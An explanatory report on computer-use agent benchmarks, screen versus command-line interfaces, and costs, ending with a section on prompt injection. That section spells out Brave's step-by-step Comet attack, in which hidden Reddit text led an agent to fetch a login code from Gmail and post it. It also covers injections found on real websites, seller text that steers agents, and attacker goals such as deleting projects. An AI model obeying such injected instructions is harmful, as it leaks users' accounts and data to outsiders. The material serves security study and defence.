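Steel.dev's leaderboard lists newer full-completion scores, including 28.25% for Sai, an agent from Simular, which has a partial score of 73.0%. That partial score is almost the same as Astra's, so an agent that scores in the seventies may still leave most tasks unfinished. Claude Fable 5.1 has a full-completion score of 41.7% and a partial score of 77.9% on the same leaderboard.

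Both companies reported their own results, and Simular helped create the benchmark. Anthropic also changed some tasks and grading for its run, so the 41.7% isn't directly comparable with the 20.6%. The scores suggest that agents have improved considerably since the release, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even on the most favourable figure, the agent fails to complete more than half of the tasks.

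### What scoring each subgoal reveals

An agent can fail a task at any point from the first click to the last, so *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. Human annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling recorded runs step by step. The researchers used these labels to test a language model as a judge, then used the model to score the new runs. Its judgments of whether a subgoal was complete matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second human.

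Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 77.7%. The two models differ by about six tasks, which is too few to rank them with confidence when the judge makes mistakes. Other models dropped much further. MiniMax M3, whose weights anyone can download, fell from 75.2% on OSWorld to 28.9%, and scored only 10.1% on tasks in less common versions of Linux. A good OSWorld score may therefore depend on the model being familiar with the desktop.

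Agents with similar overall results can also differ in how many subgoals they complete. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% of the tasks, about the same as Claude Opus 5, but it completed 93.1% of the subgoals, compared with 85.6% for Opus 5. Roughly speaking, Sol missed about a quarter of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, while Opus 5 missed more than half.

Some problems were specific to one kind of input. For Claude Opus 4.7, 86.3% of clicks made progress towards a subgoal, but only 41.0% of drags and mouse movements did. For Opus 4.8, the figure for drags and mouse movements was 74.3%. A developer couldn't have found Opus 4.7's weakness from a pass or fail result at the end of the task.

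In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. When a subgoal was impossible, such as choosing a menu option that didn't exist, Claude Sonnet 5 spent an average of 39.8 steps on it before giving up or moving on, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5. On a live website, each extra step could change something by accident.

### How small errors add up

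A common explanation for the drop on long tasks is that small errors compound. Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, steps fail independently of one another, and nothing can repair a failed step. The chance of completing a task of $n$ steps is then

$$P(n) = p^n$$

At a per-step success rate of $p$ = 99.37%, about one step in 159 fails. An agent would then complete about 83% of 30-step tasks ($0.9937^{30}$) but only 21% of 250-step tasks. To complete 99% of 250-step tasks, it would need a per-step success rate of $0.99^{1/250}$, or about 99.996%, which is one failure in roughly 25,000 steps.

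The first two results are close to the best scores when OSWorld 2.0 was released, about 83% on the old test and 20.6% on the new one. But the match depends on what counts as a step. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps, which contained about 482 separate actions. At the same error rate, the formula predicts a completion rate of 52% for 103 steps and 5% for 482 actions. The formula explains why length is a problem, but it can't predict how well an agent will do on a longer task.

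Results from OSWorld-Pro can be used to test the assumption that an agent's success at each subgoal is independent of its success at the others. If GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 93.1% chance of completing each subgoal, it would complete all nine or so in about 52% of tasks. It actually did so in 74.8%, so its missed subgoals were concentrated in fewer tasks. Some tasks were harder for the agents than others. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, completed 82.1% of tasks with less common applications but only 60.8% of those in unfamiliar Linux environments.

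Missed subgoals also cluster because each depends on the ones before it. An agent that can't find the kettle can't add it to the basket. If an agent had a 3% chance of getting stuck at each of nine subgoals and never recovered, it would finish about 76% of the tasks and 86% of the subgoals, almost exactly what Claude Opus 5 did. So the clustering is compatible with random errors, as long as one error can make the agent miss every later subgoal.

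The assumption that nothing can repair an error is easier to reject, since an agent that opens the wrong product page can usually go back. If an agent makes an error on a fraction $e$ of its steps and repairs a fraction $r$ of those errors, the formula becomes

$$P(n) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of $e$ = 0.63% per step, repairing half of the errors would raise the success rate over 250 steps from 21% to about 45%. To reach 99%, the agent would have to repair about 99.4% of its errors or make far fewer to begin with.

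*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system designed to catch such errors. A manager program assigns one subtask at a time, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. The manager treats a subtask as complete only when the auditor has confirmed it. On OSWorld 2.0, the system raised the full-completion rate of Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus from 2.8% to 8.3%, or from three tasks to nine. On a subset of 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 20.0% to 34.3%.

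These gains are encouraging but hard to attribute to auditing alone, because the system also gave each executor a fresh history and Qwen could use the command line as well as the screen. The Opus gain comes from only about five additional tasks. Even with an auditor, about two-thirds of the tasks in that subset remained unfinished.

### Faulty checkers and copied websites

All of these scores depend on the checker being right. A checker can be too lenient. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route but the checker looks only at the places along it, an agent that returned a driving route would pass. A checker can also be too strict and reject a correct document over a harmless formatting difference. The OSWorld 2.0 team looked for both faults by generating tests, having two people complete each task, and examining the runs of several agents. Most of the benchmark's checks inspect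 files and application data directly, and language-model judges contribute 11.53% of the total score.

Digitalic relays several criticisms of OSWorld from Epoch AI, including that many tasks need fewer than ten steps. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks from the command line without using the graphical interface, and another 30% or so allow shortcuts through Python scripts. About 10% depend on web data that changes. The maintainers also keep revising the instructions, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. An agent that scores 86% leaves only about 52 of the 369 tasks unsolved, so a few faulty checkers could noticeably affect the ranking of the best models.

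For web tasks, researchers also have to choose between copies of websites and the real ones. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own versions of 31 sites, including email, banking and team chat. This lets every agent start from the same state, and the checker can read the site's database afterwards. But the copies leave out the redesigns and bot-blocking of real sites, so an agent that scores well on a copied shop might still be unable to use the real one.

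HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* (2025) lists tests that run on replicas of websites and tests that run on live ones. WebArena and REAL use replicas, and REAL's are copies of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and Web Bench has 5,750 tasks on 452. Live tests include real obstacles, but the pages may change between one agent's run and the next. They also can't easily include purchases, because someone would have to pay for the items and return them.

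In the 2025 Online-Mind2Web study, people graded five leading web agents, and many of the recent ones did no better than SeeAct, a fairly simple agent from January 2024. Tom's Hardware Italia's *Un nuovo modello IA controlla il computer meglio di OpenAI e Anthropic* reports that the researchers considered earlier published results too optimistic. The agents in that study are now well out of date, but newer ones could show the same gap between automatic scores and careful human grading.

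OS-Omni, a newer live test that appeared on 27 November 2026, runs agents on Windows, Ubuntu, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Ellis (2026) reports in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* that agents still fell significantly short of people at completing long tasks and at coping with different platforms.

### When users bring their own tasks

Benchmark designers write tasks that a checker can mark, but users' own requests are often vaguer. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to bring their own tasks. Each person set up a cloud computer, for example by opening a website or uploading a file, and typed an instruction. Two anonymous agents then attempted the task on identical machines. The person watched both recordings, chose the better agent and judged whether each had succeeded.

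After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate, 52.3%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 52.0%. Three annotators independently marked a sample of 100 runs and agreed fairly well on which were correct (0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Most participants were paid, and all the agents date from 2024 or 2025, so a customer can't use these percentages to judge how well a current product would do.

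Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored only about 36% on OSWorld-Verified, well below its result with users. CoAct-1, an agent that can also write code, scored about 60% on OSWorld-Verified but 41.8% with users, so users' tasks were not uniformly harder than the benchmark's. The users' requests differed from the benchmark's, and a person watching a recording may accept a result that a strict checker would reject. The agent with the higher benchmark score did worse with users, which matters more to someone choosing an agent than either percentage.

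The users' instructions averaged about 17 words and often left out details such as the location of a file. Some agents guessed, which led to further errors, while others could pause and ask. Agents that asked one or two questions won more comparisons than those that asked none, but users were less likely to prefer agents that asked too many. This is a correlation, and the better agents may have been the ones that knew when to ask. In the kettle purchase, a good time to ask would be when the agent finds a toaster in the basket.

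## Screens compared with programmatic interfaces on the same tasks

In one carefully matched test, agents completed more tasks through the screen than through a programmatic interface. The programmatic interface did better only after researchers repaired its commands. Most programmers would expect agents to make fewer mistakes with an API from the start, because an API call can't click the wrong part of a page.

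### Why most comparisons are unfair

An agent's score depends on the task, the software's starting state, the checker and the actions the agent may take. Suppose researchers test one agent on a shop's website, where a toaster from last week is still in the basket, and another on an API that has no basket. The API agent may well place more correct orders, but only because it doesn't have to deal with the leftover toaster. A comparison is also of little use if the API agent can run any code, because it could then write the order directly into the shop's database, which no customer can do.

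*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compares agents on 45 phone tasks. Those that used only the command line beat all the screen agents, by 27 to 47% in average success rate, and took about half as many steps. On tasks that spanned several apps, no screen agent succeeded more than 11% of the time. But the researchers chose tasks that suit a command-line interface (CLI), and called the set a "CLI-Advantage Suite". The models also differed, with the screen agents running on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and at least one command-line agent running on GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model. Commands probably suit jobs that involve many items at once, but these results don't show how much of the lead would remain if both sides used the same model.

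Using one model doesn't solve the problem if the agent chooses which interface to use. *CUAWright* (2026) reports runs by GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, the test of long office tasks, with the terminal and screen both available. The agent completed 33.3% of the tasks in which it used only the terminal (10 of 30) and 25.3% of those in which it also sent mouse or keyboard input (19 of 75). But the two groups contained different tasks. The terminal-only group included installing software packages, while the mixed group included playing a dinosaur game and dragging puzzle pieces. The terminal-only group was also small enough that two fewer successes would have lowered its rate to 26.7%.

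### The same 440 tasks by screen and by command

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, set out to remove these differences. They started with desktop tasks that already had automatic checkers and kept the applications that also had commands from CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop software as sets of commands for agents, called "skills". They rewrote each instruction to describe only the result. For example, one task asks for three audio tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, without mentioning which menu creates a track. They dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface, added others for balance, and ended up with 440 tasks in 18 applications, including a word processor, an audio editor and a 3D design program.

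Both kinds of agent received the same instruction and starting state, and the same checker inspected the result. The screen agents could see screenshots and send mouse and keyboard input, but they couldn't run code. The command-line agents could look through files and run the application's commands, but they couldn't edit a document directly with their own code. The researchers set these limits in the agents' written instructions, so they held only if the agents obeyed.

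GPT-5.4 was the best screen agent and passed every check on 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, with 48.2%. Three models worked through both interfaces:

| Model | Success by screen | Success by command | Time by screen | Time by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
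| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |

When the same model was used on both sides, the screen led by 24 to 35 percentage points, compared with 11 points between the two best agents. The model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 completed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands.

Success rates varied widely by type of work. Using the screen, GPT-5.4 ranged from 42.9% to 88.2% across the 12 categories. Using commands, GPT-5.5 ranged from 9.8% on graphics debugging to 100% on tasks in a game editor. The screen agent did far better on web tasks, at 88.2% against 35.3%, although the percentages imply that there were only 17 of them. The command-line agent did better in 3D design and documents.

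Two tasks show where each interface helps. One was to draw a four-page diagram with particular shapes and labels on each page. The command-line agents created and named the pages directly, but every screen agent failed. The runs the researchers examined reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing. The other task was to add four chapter labels to an audiobook recording in Audacity, an audio editor. Audacity's interface shows users how to add labels, and all the screen agents succeeded. All the command-line agents failed because their commands didn't cover the job as fully as Audacity's menus.

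### How much the missing commands mattered

The researchers next read 80 failed runs from the best agent on each side and assigned each run one main cause. For the command-line agent, 93.8% of the failures came from commands that were missing or didn't work as documented. An agent could follow the documentation exactly and still save a file without the required setting. Default values also caused problems. When a person adds an object through a menu, the application gives it a suitable name and identifier, but a command may leave the agent to guess them.

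Most of the screen agent's failures (61.3%) were errors in carrying out a sequence of operations, such as applying them in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping early. In the other 38.7%, it couldn't find the right control or changed the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these shares are approximate, since not knowing the procedure can itself cause an agent to miss a menu.

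To test whether poor commands explained the low command-line score, the researchers compared the commands with everything the checkers looked for. The original commands could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of these checkpoints. They had Codex repair the commands to cover every checkpoint, then reran the 440 tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, ten points above the best screen agent, and its average time fell to 163 seconds.

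This procedure clearly favours the command line, because Codex could see the checkers' code when it made the repairs, and the test then used the same checkers. Developers who write commands for real customers don't know in advance exactly what will be checked. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat 69.3% as an upper bound for diagnosis and don't claim that the repaired commands would work on new tasks.

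The experiment is still good evidence about the cause of the original gap, because success rose by 21 points while the model and tasks stayed the same. It also shows that an agent can fail even with a complete set of commands. GPT-5.5 failed 30.7% of the tasks although the commands could reach every checkpoint, and its results on spreadsheets and documents got slightly worse after the repairs.

On 176 tasks, the researchers gave the screen agent step-by-step directions that named the menus and dialog boxes to use. GPT-5.4 worked about 21% faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, or one extra task. Directions are a weaker form of help than repaired commands because they leave the application unchanged. Still, the result suggests that agents often know roughly what to do on a screen but fail while doing it.

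CLI-Anything may also be unrepresentative of programmatic access in general. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) compared it with software development kits (SDKs), which are code libraries for controlling an application. On 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, a DeepSeek model succeeded on 17.4% with CLI-Anything and 68.5% with the SDKs. Wu and colleagues were promoting their own competing interface, and they counted a task as a success if any of three attempts worked, so their percentages aren't comparable with those in *GUI vs. CLI*. The 51-point gap between the two programmatic routes is still wider than any gap Zhou and colleagues found between screen and commands with the same model, so a general claim about "APIs" is not very informative unless it specifies which API was used.

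### When both interfaces offer the same operations

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck published a comparison of the two interfaces on robotics-style tasks. They built software with on-screen controls, then offered the same operations as text commands, so neither interface lacked functions the other had. The same version of Google's Gemini Flash used both. Scores run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure.

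| Task | API | Screen | Screen minus API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a described place in a 3D scene | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Reaching a place with directions from a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking part of a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
| Marking described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

Aggarwal and Welleck expect a sufficiently capable agent to do equally well through either interface, though perhaps not equally fast. Their results are consistent with this, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks each comparison used or how much the scores varied between runs. A four-point difference could therefore be due to chance, or the true difference could be larger. They also designed the software for these agents, with a visible control for each operation. Office programs hide many functions in menus and dialog boxes, so using the screen could be a bigger disadvantage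 there.

To support the same view, they cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from NeoCognition, and say the strongest agents did at least as well on it through GUIs as through APIs. They don't give its scores or describe its tasks or permitted actions, so readers can't tell whether the comparison was matched. NeoCognition is also a start-up that develops agents, and it announced a $40 million funding round in April (NeoCognition, 2026). Without the underlying results, the benchmark shouldn't count as independent support for the four-point finding.

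### Coding agents on a test of screen control

OSWorld-Verified, the corrected set of desktop tasks, is meant to measure how well agents use a computer through its screen. *Towards Universal Digital Agents*, a blog post from May 2026, describes a test in which researchers gave these tasks to two coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They installed the agents inside the test computer and passed on each instruction without adding any special component for controlling the screen.

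Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. The same models scored 78.7% and 78.0% as screen agents. The post also lists "audited" scores of 71.8% and 68.5% for the coding agents but none for the screen agents, so only the unaudited scores are comparable.

An agent built for the command line could therefore complete about half of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, even though it is a screen benchmark. If a task asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet, for example, the checker may look only at the saved file. An agent can then pass by writing the totals with a script, even if it couldn't find the right cell with a mouse. A high score is evidence that an agent can reach the required end state, which is what most users care about, but weaker evidence that it can operate an unfamiliar program by sight.

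OSWorld's choice of software probably helps coding agents too. Every task runs on Ubuntu Linux with free applications such as LibreOffice and GIMP, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark. These programs tend to store data in formats that scripts can read. By contrast, the kettle shop's old stock program may keep its records in a format that only that program can open, and the shop's website keeps its records on a server that the agent can't reach.

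The remaining gap of 25 to 28 points suggests that screen control contributes something coding ability doesn't replace. The gap can't measure that contribution exactly, because the screen and coding agents also ran in different harnesses.

### Steps, minutes and tokens

Commands usually take less time. In *GUI vs. CLI*, the three models that worked through both interfaces finished an average run 15% to 44% sooner with commands. But those averages include failed runs, and a customer who pays for ten attempts to get one kettle will want to count all ten. If an average attempt takes time $T$ and a share $p$ of attempts succeed, the time spent per completed task is

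$$T_{\text{done}} = \frac{T}{p}$$

For GPT-5.4, the time per completed task works out at about 771 seconds by screen and 1,047 seconds by command, so the command interface was slower on this measure despite being quicker per attempt. Both Claude models also took less time per completed task by screen. GPT-5.5 with the original commands needed about 390 seconds per completed task, less than every screen agent in the study, though the study didn't test GPT-5.5 on the screen. The repaired commands cut its time to about 235 seconds, though the same doubt applies to repairs made with the checkers' help.

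Cost comparisons often use tokens, the small pieces of text or image data that model providers charge for. The widely shared figure that screen use costs 45 times as much as an API comes from *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*, a post by Reflex, a company whose software generates API endpoints automatically. Reflex had one agent operate an admin panel, a website for managing a business's records, through its screen, and another call endpoints that Reflex's software had generated for the same panel. The screen agent used 53 steps and 551,000 tokens, and the API agent used 8 calls and 12,000 tokens.

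This is a vendor's demonstration on a single panel. The screen agent at first failed because it didn't realise the page showed only some of the records, and Reflex then rewrote the agent's instructions as a 14-step walkthrough. In a Hacker News thread, *Computer Use is 45x more expensive than structured APIs*, one reader objected that a single sample isn't a benchmark. Another, who sells a browser agent, replied that a well-designed one can use fewer tokens than a badly designed API. The figure also leaves out the cost of building an API where none exists.

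The arithmetic behind the ratio is more useful than the ratio itself. The screen agent took 6.6 times as many steps and used 6.9 times as many tokens in each, and the two factors multiply to about 46. Longer runs tend to have costlier steps because the harness sends the model its history again every time. If each step adds $c$ tokens to the history and the harness deletes nothing, the total input over $n$ steps is

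$$c\,(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

Under this formula, 53 steps use about 40 times as much input as 8 steps, even if a screenshot is no larger than an API reply. Deleting old screenshots slows the growth. *OSWorld-Gold*, a study of agents' speed, found that each step late in a task can take three times as long as a step at the beginning, and the lengthening history may be part of the reason. It also found that agents can spend tens of minutes on jobs that a person does in a few.

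### Agents that use both

An agent can use both interfaces in one task. It could look up the kettle's price through an API and pay on the website if the API doesn't accept orders. When GPT-5.6 Sol was free to mix the two in the *CUAWright* runs, it sent mouse or keyboard input in 75 of 105 tasks, though sometimes only to bring a window to the front or check an application.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) gives a cleaner estimate of what the combination adds, because it tested agents on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and then with both the screen and the command line. The researchers' own model completed 41 more tasks with both, a gain of about 17 percentage points. They compared effort only on tasks that an agent had solved both ways, which keeps quick failures from making either method look efficient. The 244 tasks exclude those involving several applications or the operating system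 itself, so the gain might be different on a full day's work.

CoAct-1, which also combines clicking with code, did much worse on users' own tasks than on OSWorld-Verified, so such gains may not carry over to everyday use. A script that works on a benchmark's well-organized files may help less with a vague request or a website that offers no direct access to its data.

Mixed agents are also harder to diagnose. Zhou and colleagues kept their agents to one interface because, with both available, it is hard to tell whether an agent succeeded by using the application or by bypassing it. This matters in practice because if an agent edits a file on disk while the same document is open in a window, the next save from that window could overwrite the agent's work.

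### Redesigning software for agents

Developers can also change the software instead of the agent. According to Wu and colleagues, software companies have for years been making their applications easier for agents to use without intending to. They gave two models the same tasks in four successive releases of each of six desktop applications. The models worked through each release's programmatic interface, and both did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six applications. In QGIS, a mapping program, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 33% to 65%.

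One QGIS task was to map countries by economic output, divided into equal intervals. In the older release, the agent had to work out eleven ranges and assemble them through a chain of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns and 662,000 input tokens. The newer release had a single operation that needed only the interval width, and the same agent succeeded in 11 turns with 36,000 tokens.

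From such cases, Wu and colleagues identify three properties that help agents: the agent can find out what operations exist, the operations match what users want to do, and the agent can read back the result. Their system, ANIS, generates commands designed around these properties for installed applications. In the 368-task comparison, its basic commands raised the DeepSeek model's success rate from 68.5% with the SDKs to 72.3%, and longer commands that combined several operations raised it to 74.5%. The first gain is only about 14 tasks, but the basic commands also cut token use by roughly 73%. For an agent that can already program an application, better commands seem to reduce token costs more than they reduce failures.

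Changes to the visible interface can also help screen agents. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for places where a well-known set of design rules for human users fails agents. A person recognises an unlabelled basket icon and notices a message that appears for a second, but an agent working from occasional screenshots may miss both. The researchers recommend keeping important information visible, leaving controls in consistent places, giving each step a clear way forward and back, and providing instructions that an agent can follow directly.

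The researchers built pairs of similar programs, one with an ordinary design and one with these changes, and tested agents on both. The changes consistently improved success rates, by up to 46 percentage points. That figure comes from tasks that the researchers wrote to involve the redesigned parts, and the agents ran on fairly small models, which probably had more to gain from clear labels than the strongest models would. In a separate study with people, the changes did not noticeably reduce usability.

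A shop that wanted agents' business could therefore label its basket icon and keep "Added to basket" on the screen, with little effect on its human customers. A shop that wanted to deter agents could leave the icon without a label and let the message disappear. A reader in the Hacker News thread suggested changing the button labels on every visit and moving elements as the mouse moves.

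## Prompt injection through web pages and apps

The product page for the KT-1702 kettle includes content the shop didn't write, such as customer reviews, other buyers' answers to questions and adverts from outside companies. An agent may read all of this before clicking "Add to basket". Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in such content so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. For example, someone could post a kettle review that ends by telling any AI agent to open the user's past purchases and copy them into a public reply.

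### Whose instructions the agent follows

An agent can also do harm without any injection. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) sort the risks partly by where the harm starts. In direct misuse, the user asks for the harm, for example by telling the agent to flood a rival shop with fake reviews. In ordinary error, nobody intends the harm, as when an agent sent to buy a kettle also buys a toaster left in the basket last week. In indirect injection, the harm starts with an outsider, whose text the agent treats as an order.

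Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this may do little against prompt injection, because an injected instruction is often something the user could properly ask for. For example, a customer might ask an agent to open their order history, and an attacker could put the same instruction in a product review.

Phishing resembles prompt injection, but it works by deceiving visitors about what a page is. A phishing page might imitate a well-known shop and ask for card details. An agent that pays there is still trying to do what the user asked, but in the wrong place. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) treats such deception of web agents as a separate threat, social engineering, and proposes a separate defence. In practice the two overlap, since many injections contain a lie as well as an order. A planted comment might claim that the agent has to visit a certain page before it can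 finish its task.

### One stream for orders and data

In the control loop described earlier, the model chooses each action from the task $q$ and the history $h_t$. The equation lists them separately, but the model receives them as one long input, along with the developer's rules. Any text on the page becomes part of $h_t$ and can change the probability of every later action. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to this mixing, because applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data.

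Ordinary software solved a similar problem long ago. When a customer types something into a shop's search box, well-written code passes the text to the database separately from the command, so the database searches for the text even if it looks like a command. A harness can label the page's content as untrusted, but those labels are more input for the model. Training makes the model follow them most of the time but doesn't guarantee that it will.

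A developer can't tell the model to ignore every instruction on a page, because the agent has to follow some of them to complete its task. For example, an agent buying a kettle may have to follow the instruction "Enter your postcode to continue". A user may also ask the agent to follow someone else's guide. The model therefore has to judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement in the same text that contains the malicious instruction.

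In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers and attributed every surveyed attack on the layer where agents use tools to "principal trust inversion". This roughly means that the agent takes orders from a party with no authority to give them. One person classified all the papers, so the finding rests on a single judgement, but it fits the mixed-input explanation.

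### What screens add to the problem

Agents that use APIs have the same weakness. Suppose a shop offers a command, `get_reviews("KT-1702")`, that returns customer reviews. The API can guarantee that each review is text, but not that the text is free of instructions, and the harness puts it into the same input as everything else. Li and colleagues cite InjecAgent, a test of tool-calling agents, in which an agent built on GPT-4 was vulnerable 24–47% of the time. Attackers can also hide instructions in tool descriptions, which the agent reads to learn what each tool does.

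An API can still reduce the agent's exposure to prompt injection. The reply to `create_order` might contain only an order number and a delivery date, with no text written by strangers. On a web page, the agent has to take in whatever surrounds the price in order to read it. Anthropic also points to the range of actions a browser agent can take. It can open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, and an attacker who influences the agent can exploit any of these actions.

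Whether a model sees a page as text or as a screenshot can also affect how well it detects injections. A screenshot leaves out text hidden in the page's code but can include text inside pictures, and some models are much worse at spotting an attack in an image. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored models on how well they caught injections while avoiding false alarms, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fell from 78 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 83 to 79.

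In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The two settings also differed in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the interface.

### From a Reddit comment to the user's inbox

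The best-known demonstration of prompt injection against a browser agent comes from Brave, which makes a rival browser. *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Chaikin and Sahib on 20 August 2025, described a vulnerability in Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, it sent part of the page to the model without distinguishing that text from the user's request.

Their demonstration went as follows:

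1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit, with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the discussion in Comet and clicks the button for a summary.
3. The agent reads the hidden instructions along with the rest of the discussion and starts to carry them out.
4. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and finds the user's email address.
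5. It starts a new login with that address, so Perplexity emails a one-time code.
6. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
7. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account. The user had clicked once and asked only for a summary.

Each step would have been legitimate if the user had wanted it, so the same-origin policy, an important browser protection, didn't stop the attack. The policy prevents code on one website from reading data on another, so a script on Reddit can't read a user's Gmail. But Comet's agent went to Gmail as the user would, with the user's session. The attacker only needed to post a comment on Reddit, not control the site.

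Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared to be solved, and Brave published its account a week later. After more testing, Brave added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. The demonstration proves that the attack was possible but doesn't show that criminals were using it. Brave competes with Perplexity, so it had an interest in showing the fault, though it published enough detail for others to check. Sahib says in a later post on his own website, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, that further disclosures showed the problem to be industry-wide.

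### What people have planted on real websites

Khodayari and colleagues looked for injections that were already online. Their program searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 telltale phrases. Because the same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about injection, two reviewers checked the matches, some of them in groups. Including extra finds from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

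Prompt injections appear on a small share of web pages, although the paper calls the practice widespread. The researchers found them on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or roughly eight per million addresses. The true number is probably higher, since a search for known phrases misses reworded attacks and most attacks in other languages. Common Crawl also underrepresents pages behind a login, where a personal agent may do much of its work.

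Most of the injections weren't trying to rob anyone. The main aims were these, and one injection could have several:

| Aim | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random or corrupted output |
| Protecting content | 4,093 | Don't reuse personal details or copyrighted text |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the response |
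| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product or cite this page |
| Stealing data | 13 | Reveal hidden instructions or secrets |

Site operators had themselves placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl. Only 1.8% came from user comments and similar contributions, the route that Brave used against Comet. This suggests that most people who plant injections today are website owners annoyed by scrapers, and that a shopping agent seldom encounters an injection written to steal from its user. The figures are weaker evidence about future attacks, because agents with access to email and payments are a recent and more rewarding target.

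Very few of the injections were meant for people to see. About half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. When the researchers loaded the pages with injections in their ordinary content, they found only 236 that a person could see. An agent working only from screenshots would therefore have missed nearly all of the 15,387 injections.

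The researchers tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received plain text, and in 1.1% when they received page code. Page code may help because it shows that the text was hidden, which plain text does not. Small models followed the injections most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. But the models also failed to produce a usable answer in a fifth of the runs with page code, often because the page was too long, and these failures account for part of the apparent resistance. The test covered only summaries, and an agent that can click and send messages may behave differently.

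Sellers have an incentive to inject instructions that make agents promote their products. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, tested injections in the text that a provider supplies about its own product. The text told the agent to favour that product, connect it to what the agent knew about the user and offer help with it afterwards. It could do this without containing private information because the agent already had the user's preferences. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the promoted option more often in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. The average increase ranged from 34 to 77 percentage points across the three environments.

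The users in that study were language models, so the percentages can't be used to predict what human shoppers would do. The method is still troubling because the agent breaks no access rule. A seller's description might lead the agent to recommend a £39 kettle because "you mentioned that you like quiet appliances". Every fact in that recommendation may be true, but the seller chose the kettle before the agent knew anything about the customer.

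### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

Researchers define a successful attack in different ways. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as hijacked if it turns from the user's task to the attacker's, but counts the attack as successful end to end only if the agent completes the attacker's goal.

One prompt injection test runs on copies of GitLab, the code-hosting service, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker can post comments or start discussions but can't change the layout or create pop-ups, so a stranger could carry out the same attacks on a legitimate website. The test includes 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, changing the email address on an account and making the attacker an owner of the project. The user's requests are simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to a discussion.

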